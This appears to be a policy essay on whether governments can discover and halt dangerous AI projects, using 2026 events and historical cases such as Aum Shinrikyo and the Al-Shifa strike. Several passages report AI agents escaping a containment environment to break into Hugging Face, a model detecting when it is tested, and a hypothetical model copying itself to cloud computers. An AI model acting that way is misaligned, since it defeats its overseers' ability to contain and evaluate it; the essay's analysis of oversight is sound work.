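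The administration's general response to the summer's incidents was an agreement with the industry. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a White House Accord that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

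The commitments were given deadlines on 3 December, when officials met all six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep those models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

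These measures would help a government find out about a dangerous project if the auditors tell officials what they see, but they do not give anyone outside the company the power to stop it. The auditor works for the company, and the committee is part of the company's board.

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it intends to consult groups including AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. The task force has 120 days to send the president recommendations on overseeing the technology, so they should arrive in February 2027.

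*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Clayton told his interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody's website. But he also said that officials wanted to stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments". In MeriTalk's account of the interview, he discusses incident reports, repairs and responsibility for harm, but no circumstances in which the government would close a project.

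A second task force, at the Department of Justice, has even less to do with that question. The department announced it on 5 November to coordinate its AI investigations and lawsuits. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum is mainly about protecting America's lead in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. In it, the department also asks for advice on laws that would promote innovation without burdensome regulation. A developer that carelessly caused a disaster might well break some law the department enforces, but in the memorandum the department treats AI companies more as assets to protect than as possible sources of danger.

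### The November elections

The midterm elections made a stronger law more likely but did not change what officials could do in 2026. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' anger. Wiblin is campaigning for slower AI development, which gives him a reason to interpret the result as support for it. But he also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed the technology down.

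Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks Congress could not override a veto of any bill strong enough to slow the companies. He thinks milder measures have a better chance, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and possibly a "kill switch" requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act had been before Congress since July.

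Wiblin thinks support in Congress grew most because of the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned as he left that AI could kill everyone. He expects that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another shock at least as large. Such a shock is often called a warning shot, meaning a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade decision-makers that a danger is real. By his account, one had already happened in 2026, and it persuaded legislators much more than it did the president.

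### The request to pause cryptography research

An episode that nobody involved has confirmed may be the most interesting one for the first claim. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately alerted the government to unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Technology companies supported the call to upgrade, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

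The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private, asking OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptographic research from the rest of the company.

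Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that researchers had made a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. But he saw no immediate danger, and American agencies also said that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use.

If the report is accurate, this is the only known case in 2026 of the US government asking frontier AI companies to stop a line of research. The June order and the GPT-5.6 request both concerned finished models. The NSA wanted the work to continue with fewer participants and under its supervision, which is closer to the takeover Nick Bostrom forecast than to a prohibition.

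### The episodes and the six premises

The table sets each response beside the event that prompted it.

| Episode | Known harm | What a government did |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | None made public | Binding order, lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | None before general release | Asked for a delay |
| Medicare access, June | Alleged access to non-public data | Forensic inquiry in Australia |
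| Hugging Face break-in, July | Intrusion into another company | No known order to halt |
| Visa applications, May to August | 20 incomplete applications | Told Anthropic to help and to prevent a repetition |
| Probing of government sites, by September | Unwanted probing | No known order to halt |
| Cryptographic discovery, autumn | None yet; possible weakening of encryption | Reportedly asked for a pause |

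The severity of the event did not determine the response. The only binding order followed a report in which, by Anthropic's account, nobody had come to harm, while a real break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of agents led to no known order. Several explanations are possible. Jassy could reach a cabinet member by telephone, and Hugging Face is a much smaller company. Export controls suit a product that foreigners can use better than an internal test that has gone wrong. The Hugging Face attack was also over before anyone in government could have stopped it, whereas Fable 5 was still on sale when the order went out. Seven episodes are too few to separate these explanations, but each explanation depends on circumstances that could favour a deadly project as easily as a harmless one.

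Officials learned of the two most technical dangers from companies. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but it was Amazon that raised the alarm. In the cryptographic case, the developers reported the danger themselves. The first premise held in both cases because someone in the industry chose to tell the government.

The US officials who acted in 2026 were worried about cyberattacks, the financial system, encryption and intrusions into websites. None of them is on record as judging any of these projects to be an existential threat, so neither the mild response to the Hugging Face break-in nor the June order tests the first claim. The year's events show only how the US government treated projects that it considered dangerous in more ordinary ways.

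In those cases the government consistently chose to let the work continue. Lutnick required a licence only for foreign users, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 partly because Anthropic's sign-up process left it unable to sort customers by nationality. In its other interventions, the government sought a later release, better-protected websites and a smaller research team.

The companies complied, so the government's authority and means of enforcement were hardly tested. Nobody had to enter a building or cut off the power. The government had no law written for the purpose. An executive order on AI that Trump had signed ten days before the June order expressly declined to authorise a compulsory licensing system for new models, so Commerce used export-control law. Anthropic may have complied partly because it believed, as it said on the first day, that the affair was a misunderstanding and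 that it would soon have its models back. A company facing permanent closure would have much more reason to go to court or to refuse.

A willing company may also be unable to stop its own system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal or institutional means if the harm was to information, the economy or society, and mostly lacked technical means if the harm was physical or involved AI agents. Few of these incidents can have been close to catastrophic, and language models did the classifying. Still, the result suggests that as AI systems act more on their own, legal authority will matter less and the ability to interrupt them will matter more.

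The June order is the best evidence of how quickly the government can act. It came no more than three days after the launch of Fable 5, and Jassy's call came between the two. A state that can go from a warning to a binding order that quickly is not inherently slow. But the order covered only one company's two newest models, and competing models that Anthropic says could do the same things stayed on sale.

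It also came after the release. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test, when OpenAI's agents escaped an environment the company had built to contain them. A government that waits for a product launch before intervening would have been too late to stop that attack, and a system capable of killing everyone might also do so before it is launched.

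## Finding out that a dangerous project exists

In the early 1990s a Japanese sect called Aum Shinrikyo set out to make 70 tonnes of sarin, a nerve gas, intending to kill on an enormous scale. Japan had a strong and well-funded state, but the police raided the sect only after it had attacked the Tokyo subway. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the story largely from interviews and correspondence with former members, several of them on death row.

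### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religious movement that had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. He taught that Armageddon was close, and that year he decided to hasten it.

The sect's first crimes were meant to protect its reputation. In September 1988 a follower drowned during training, and the leaders secretly burned the body because Aum was about to apply for legal recognition as a religion. A witness later wanted to leave, and Asahara had him strangled. Recognition brought tax advantages and legal protection against interference by the state. Tokyo's government at first refused it because parents had complained about children who had joined. Members confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the government relented in August 1989.

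That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to the sect, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. An Aum badge was in the flat. When the police came to question the sect 16 days after the murders, Asahara had already left for Germany.

Aum tried biological weapons first. Between March and July 1990 it brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, and released it in Tokyo between 20 and 40 times. Nobody fell ill or noticed. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in the city, but the strain was a harmless vaccine strain. The neighbours complained about the stench, the police made inquiries, and Aum moved the work to its compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji.

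The chemical programme went better. In the summer of 1993 Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the sect, made his first few grams of sarin, and Aum began building a factory for the 70 tonnes. About 100 members worked on it, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin, but Tsuchiya's laboratory made enough for an attack. On the night of 27 June 1994, members drove a truck carrying 30 litres of it to the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule in a case involving the sect. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes. The attack killed eight people and injured 200, though the judges survived. The police found weedkiller in the home of one of the victims, concentrated on him and overlooked Aum.

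In July 1994 villagers in Kamikuishiki complained of a strange smell, and in November an accident at the factory released more fumes. The police took soil from just outside the compound and found a by-product of making sarin. Newspapers reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. Aum expected a raid, so it destroyed its stock of about 20 litres of sarin and put a statue of the Buddha at the factory entrance.

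The police now had strong evidence, but no Japanese law prohibited making poison gas, and they could act only on a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. A fingerprint then linked a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for 22 March. The sect found out, and on 18 March its leaders planned an attack on trains that ran close to police headquarters, timed for the change of shift. Two days later, five members punctured bags of hastily made sarin on the subway. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 went to hospital.

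The raids began on 22 March, as planned. Within days 2,500 officers had raided Aum's compounds across Japan, some carrying caged canaries to warn them of gas, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). They found ingredients for 6.5 tons of sarin. The police found so many dangerous chemicals at Kamikuishiki that they suspended the search until army experts arrived, according to The Herald's *Nerve gas ingredients found in cult raid*. Officers detained members for riding stolen bicycles, running red lights and, in one case, failing to return a library book. More than 300 were in custody by early May, and the police found Asahara on 16 May. Aum lost its status as a religious organisation later that year, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

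The Japanese state had enough force to close Aum at any time after the Sakamoto murders, but did not use it for more than five years. The lack of a law on poison gas explains only part of the delay, since the police found plenty of minor charges once they wanted them. The raid came two days after the subway attack, but the police had set the date before the attack, so it is not quite true that only a massacre could persuade them to act.

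### Why the police were slow

Danzig and colleagues blame the wide freedom religious groups had, a fragmented police force and a general lack of concern about terrorism. VICE likewise reports that the police stayed away from religious groups before the Aum affair.

Most of the signs also had an ordinary explanation. In October 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was preparing to make chemical weapons on the site. In September 1993 Australian customs officers searched the luggage of a group from Aum and found hydrochloric acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. Two of the group were Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological weapons programme, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, who later helped to make sarin. Each paid a fine of 2,400 Australian dollars for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft.

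A more determined investigator might still have misjudged the sect. Danzig and colleagues point out that it would have seemed bizarre and basically harmless to someone who knew only about its search for uranium, but formidable to someone who saw only its chemical work. The researchers had years to question cooperative insiders, and they still had to correct their first edition, which wrongly said the factory had produced a little sarin. They advise governments not to expect too much of intelligence agencies.

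They also want those agencies to look at eccentric groups that seem harmless, since a few will be dangerous. This would produce many false alarms. Ian Reader, an expert on Aum, told VICE that security forces had used the memory of the sect to push for bigger surveillance budgets and more control over religious groups. He described Aum's successors as small and inefficient.

Policing did some good even when the police knew only part of what Aum was doing. The arrests of 1990 frightened the sect into dismantling its first chemical plant. The sarin used on the subway was only 35% pure, half the purity of the Matsumoto batch, because Aum had destroyed its better stock in January and had to work in a hurry. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure disrupted Aum's work considerably but did not deter it. But the approaching raid also triggered the attack. A state that investigates slowly,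 and lets its target know, can make an attack weaker but more likely.

### The Khan network

Intelligence services knew much more about Abdul Qadeer Khan and still let his business run for years. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme, and later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers.

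Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 to leave Khan alone because it wanted to keep watching him. George Tenet, then the agency's director, said in February 2004 that its spies had worked with the British to penetrate the network over several years. The network collapsed only after October 2003, when the authorities seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

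There were reasons to wait before stopping Khan. Watching him could reveal who his customers were, and the United States badly wanted Pakistan's help after 2001. But his customers received more equipment in the meantime. Khan ran a state laboratory, so he was never a purely private operator, and his sales did not threaten to kill everyone. The case is still a reason not to assume that discovering a dangerous project is harder than stopping it. A government with a spy inside a project has a reason to delay, because closing the project would end a steady supply of information.

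### What a state can see of an AI project

A government can learn that a frontier AI developer exists without using spies. Large data centres need land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and satellites can photograph them. The most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, whose sales records show who buys them in bulk. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests watching for sudden large purchases of AI hardware, much as analysts already use public information to track military procurement.

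With the present generation of frontier models, a state looking for a dangerous project can start with a short list of very large data centers. If such a project needed only a personal computer, as Nick Bostrom assumed in 2014, the state would have to search among many millions of machines.

Officials can learn little from those buildings about what the models inside can do. From the street, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Officials who know how many chips a company has can estimate how much computing it could put into a model, but that is only a rough guide to the model's abilities. Once a model is on sale, customers and competitors can test it, which is how Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. Nobody outside a company can test a model that it uses only internally, so the state depends on the company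 or one of its employees to disclose what the model can do.

A secret weapons laboratory presents almost the opposite problem. It is hard to find, but inspectors who get inside can take samples. Soil at Kamikuishiki revealed Aum's sarin, and Danzig and colleagues note that a chemist can measure the strength and purity of a chemical agent within an hour. Biological agents take much longer to assess, and Aum's own leaders never knew whether Endo had produced a deadly strain of anthrax.

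AI models resemble the anthrax more than the sarin in this respect. Their developers can run thousands of tests and still be unsure what a model would do in other conditions. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a model can detect when it is being tested, so the testers can no longer rely on a good result.

The physical signs would also become less useful if the model left the building. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. It would then run alongside ordinary customers' programs, and the government could no longer use the list of large buildings to find it. The company may not notice such an escape at once either. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

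### How well prepared governments are

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would cope with three AI emergencies: a developer losing control of its system, a foreign power stealing model weights, and people using a public model to help make biological weapons. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario and asked when officials would learn of the danger and what they could then do. This method can expose gaps in a plan but can't measure how often a government would fail.

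In two of the three stories, company staff are the first to see the danger. In the loss-of-control story, a new model speeds up the company's AI research roughly tenfold. A few employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The study quotes an open letter from former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, who complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts. Much of what worried them was legal, as making sarin had been in Japan.

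President Biden's executive order of October 2023, then in force, required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and required owners of large computing clusters to report their locations. But it did not require anyone to run safety tests, and a company had no duty to report a dangerous ability that its engineers noticed during ordinary work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending even these limited duties.

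The study found a further weakness in how warnings pass from the officials who receive them to those who can act on them. A junior official might not know where to send the report. A senior one might dismiss it because they don't see why a model that is good at AI research is a matter of national security. In both cases the state has, in a sense, already found out. The Japanese case was similar, because different officials held different pieces of evidence.

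Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with researchers at the leading companies, perhaps monthly, and a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency. They also wanted government auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The outside evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 would not be officials, so someone would still have to pass their findings to the government.

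Two years after that study, Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis of any kind. They listed 65 capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, but had time to rate only 13 on whether a competent government could improvise them in time across a range of scenarios. They concluded that all but one of the 13 needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

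Those results are tentative. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, rated each capability at most twice and describe their data as underpowered. They also assumed a generally competent government rather than auditing a real one. Their criticism of British planning has firmer support, because it concerns published rules. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. The British government also classes AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Planners who follow these rules will have little reason to look for early signs of an AI catastrophe.

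### Incident reporting

A state that depends on companies for information can require them to provide it. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system for the United States modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident.

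Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, then discovers that somebody is using it to prepare an attack on a substation. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack had not happened. The agency would coordinate any emergency response and investigate the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents. It could also order developers to improve their safeguards.

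The main advantage of this definition is that it includes near misses, which nuclear operators already report. In 2024 an American utility reported that a backup containment system at one of its plants had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The main drawback is that a company could reduce its reporting duties by claiming very little in its national security case. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency might review each case before release.

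The proposal covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. As it stands, it would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

The duties actually in force in December 2026 are weaker:

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
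- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Mengesha and colleagues also count Article 73, the reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, as applying since 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed its rules for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so it is doubtful how much Article 73 covers yet.
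- **New York.** The RAISE Act will add another reporting duty, but only from January 2027.

No federal law imposes a general duty of this kind, although the Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control and the theft of model weights count only if they cause death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise focuses on harm that has already occurred, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

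Of these measures, only the Californian summaries are aimed directly at models that outsiders cannot see. They could give officials early warning of a dangerous project, but the company does the assessment and writes the summary itself. If it has failed to notice what its model can do, or has persuaded itself that the risk is small, the office will receive a reassuring summary. Mengesha and colleagues add that reporting laws depend on an authority that can trace an incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage, but do not specify how the state will acquire those abilities.

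## Judging the danger to be existential

A government can know a lot about a project and still not believe that it could kill everyone. Japanese police had physical evidence of what Aum Shinrikyo was making, because they found a by-product of sarin in soil outside the sect's compound. Officials cannot collect physical evidence of this kind about an AI system that does not exist yet. If they are warned that such a system might escape human control, they have to decide how likely that is and how likely it would have to be before they acted.

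### How likely a disaster has to be

Economists use a simple rule under which stopping a project is worthwhile when p × L > C, where p is the probability of disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of stopping the project. Stopping is therefore justified only when p is greater than C/L.

The US government already puts a dollar value on preventing a death when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025.

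At $13.7 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,700 trillion. A stop that cost $1 trillion would be justified if the probability of losing them all were above roughly 0.02%, and the 2025 value gives almost the same answer. If the stop wiped out Anthropic's entire value, which investors put at $1.3 trillion in November 2026, the threshold would be about 0.03%. Even if it cost $30 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year, the threshold would be only about 0.6%.

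These figures apply the method far beyond the small risks it is based on. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from the small amounts people pay to avoid small risks, and no population could pay 150 times its annual output to save itself. But even if L were a hundred times too high, the threshold for a stop costing $1 trillion would be only 2%.

A more serious problem is that p should be the amount by which the stop lowers the chance of disaster. If a competitor would build the same system a few months later, closing one company might remove only a tenth of the danger, and the original risk would have to be 0.2% to justify the same cost. Stopping the company could also raise the chance of an equally deadly accident abroad, and an increase of 0.02 percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit. The cadets and staff at West Point who expected their government to let advanced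 AI go ahead were making a version of this argument.

### Why governments do not use the rule

The rule works well for road safety because officials can count crashes. There are no past human extinctions to count, so the probability has to be estimated in another way, sometimes from physics. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, retells the story in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute. He points out that AI scientists have no similar calculation to reassure them. The probabilities they quote, whether high or low, are personal judgements.

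Those judgements differ too much for the rule to settle anything. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.001% implies that removing it is worth $47 billion, while one who puts it at 10% implies $470 trillion. A minister who hears both can justify almost any policy. The low threshold also makes the rule easy to exploit, because anyone who convinces the government that the chance of extinction is one in 4,000 can have an industry closed. Officials hear many frightening theories, and most of them are wrong. Planners often guard against this by ignoring very small probabilities, as British officials do in the National Security Risk Assessment.

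Governments also give little weight to people abroad and people not yet born. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) describes the conflict between a leader's special duty to citizens and the general duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, and argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible. If the US government valued everyone on earth as it values Americans, the threshold for a $1 trillion stop would fall to about one in 110,000. But if it cared only about living Americans, it would still have to act at one in 4,700, so indifference to foreigners cannot explain much inaction on a threat that would also kill everyone at home. Short-sightedness probably explains more, because a minister who expects to leave office in two years has little reason to use up political support on a danger that may be ten years away.

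An official who acts also has trouble proving that the decision was right. If a government closes a laboratory and no disaster follows, supporters will say the closure worked and critics will say there was never any danger. Any harm done by the closure, however, is visible immediately. Anthropic publicly protested the June 2026 order against Fable 5, which may have been a false alarm, the same day it was issued.

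### Bostrom's condition in 2026

Nick Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI projects once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might arrive soon. He thought the political elite might then restrict or outlaw the work if they were convinced of the risk.

By 2026 many prestigious people were saying so. Scientists and heads of AI companies took their warnings to Congress and the UN Security Council. In 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be developed safely and the public consented. Browne signed it too. As defence secretary he had seen secret information on what a nuclear war would do, and he now calls superintelligence "a threat analogous in scale". He wants Britain to ban it at home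 and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He speaks with authority about nuclear war, but on AI he relies on what scientists have told him, as any minister would. He also reached this view after leaving the job in which he could have acted on it.

It is less clear that scientists commonly share the belief. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, reported that 76% of 475 researchers it surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The result is old for this field and concerns only one route, and a researcher could reject that route while expecting another to work soon. A sceptical official could still cite the result accurately.

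Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) uses the survey as part of a fuller case for doubt. It argues that growth in AI ability cannot stay exponential, that training ever larger models was bringing smaller gains, and that AI systems are tools with no purposes of their own. It also considers other harms more urgent when research money is short. Later events have weakened some of this case. In July 2025 Brookings saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later OpenAI's agents organised the Hugging Face break-in, and AI companies were soon reporting previously unknown weaknesses in encryption. The sceptics are still right that nobody has demonstrated a system able to kill everyone.

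Brookings accepts that a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal could resist being switched off, and calls building superintelligence "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on the problem. Browne and the sceptics therefore disagree mostly about timing. That matters to a government because an official who thinks the danger is decades away can reasonably pay for research and leave the companies alone.

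Officials have said little to suggest that they consider the danger existential. Brookings wrote in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and that the international AI summit in Paris that year had moved away from the subject. In 2026 American officials talked about hacking, the financial system, encryption and the country's lead in AI. President Trump's choice of the director of national intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force fits part of Bostrom's forecast, but intelligence agencies may well be paying attention now without believing that the technology could end humanity.

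The word "existential" in an official document is weak evidence that a government believes a danger threatens everyone's survival. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a report on the year's progress, ministers wrote that biological risks pose "an existential threat to our way of life", as COVID-19 had shown. They announced a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion. They evidently meant a terrible disruption that the country would survive, and the sum is consistent with that meaning.

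### The strike on Al-Shifa

Governments sometimes use force on thin evidence. On 7 August 1998, bombers attacked the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden's network and "involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons" (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*). Its owner, the businessman Salah Idris, denied both charges and later sued.

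The main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the plant. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. The United States also cited intercepted communications. The Independent reported that an American official told reporters the government knew "with high confidence" that Al-Shifa made the chemical. He added that nobody had seen the factory sell any commercial products, and that Sudanese soldiers patrolled its perimeter. Journalists reached the ruins within hours and soon found facts that conflicted with the American account, including who owned the factory.

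Chemists had questions about the sample. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the agent supposedly collected it two months before the strike and the laboratory analysed it a month later, but that officials released little else about it. If those dates are right, the government had the result for some weeks before the embassy bombings, and only afterwards treated it as grounds for an attack. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample could show only that EMPTA had been present months earlier, and that a target is lawful only if it is serving a military purpose at the time of the attack. It asked the US government to compensate the injured and the relatives of the person who died.

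Later tests suggested otherwise. Thomas Tullius, a chemist, reported on samples from 13 places at the site, including an undamaged septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist website that opposed the strike. Fire or weather might have removed traces elsewhere, but was less likely to have removed them from the tank. The American government kept its evidence secret, rejected Sudan's call for an investigation by the UN Security Council and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil, as Human Rights Watch later recorded.

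The government had some evidence for its case. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, testified in an American court about its activities in Sudan. The New York Review of Books called his testimony partial but striking corroboration that the group had been involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. Even so, this could have happened without the Al-Shifa factory playing any part. Al-Shifa was probably a false alarm, but this hasn't been proven.

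The United States seems to have needed much less evidence to act than Japan did with Aum. Japanese police had soil from beside a real nerve-gas programme and were still preparing a raid months later, while the Americans destroyed a factory on the basis of one disputed sample. The Japanese police faced a legally protected religion at home, whereas the United States had just been attacked and was firing at a poor country that could not hit back. A mistake would mostly harm Sudanese people, so C was low for Washington. A large American AI company would be a very different target. Nerve gas made in one factory also threatened far fewer people than an existential threat would, so the strike shows more about how a frightened government treats evidence than about how it would judge a danger to everyone.

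### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror life, which did not yet exist, could pose an existential danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared alongside a 299-page technical report.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed sugars in its DNA and left-handed amino acids in its proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems detect germs with molecules that fit their shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium at all, and it could grow inside a person until it killed them. Viruses could not infect it and amoebae could not digest it, so if it escaped into soil or rivers, it might spread through whole ecosystems, killing crops and animals that also failed to detect it.

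The New York Times (2024) described how the scientists reached this view. Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology at MIT, raised his concerns with Open Philanthropy, a large funder, which brought researchers trying to build mirror cells together with specialists in immunology, plants and evolution. They spent weeks searching the literature for a reason to think the danger was not real, but found none. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and thought the idea "inherently incredibly cool", gave up the work along with her colleagues.

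The US government had been paying for such research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), the National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two university groups that aimed to design, construct and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Officials knew about the project because they had read the application. People outside government were the first to judge it a possible catastrophe, five years later.

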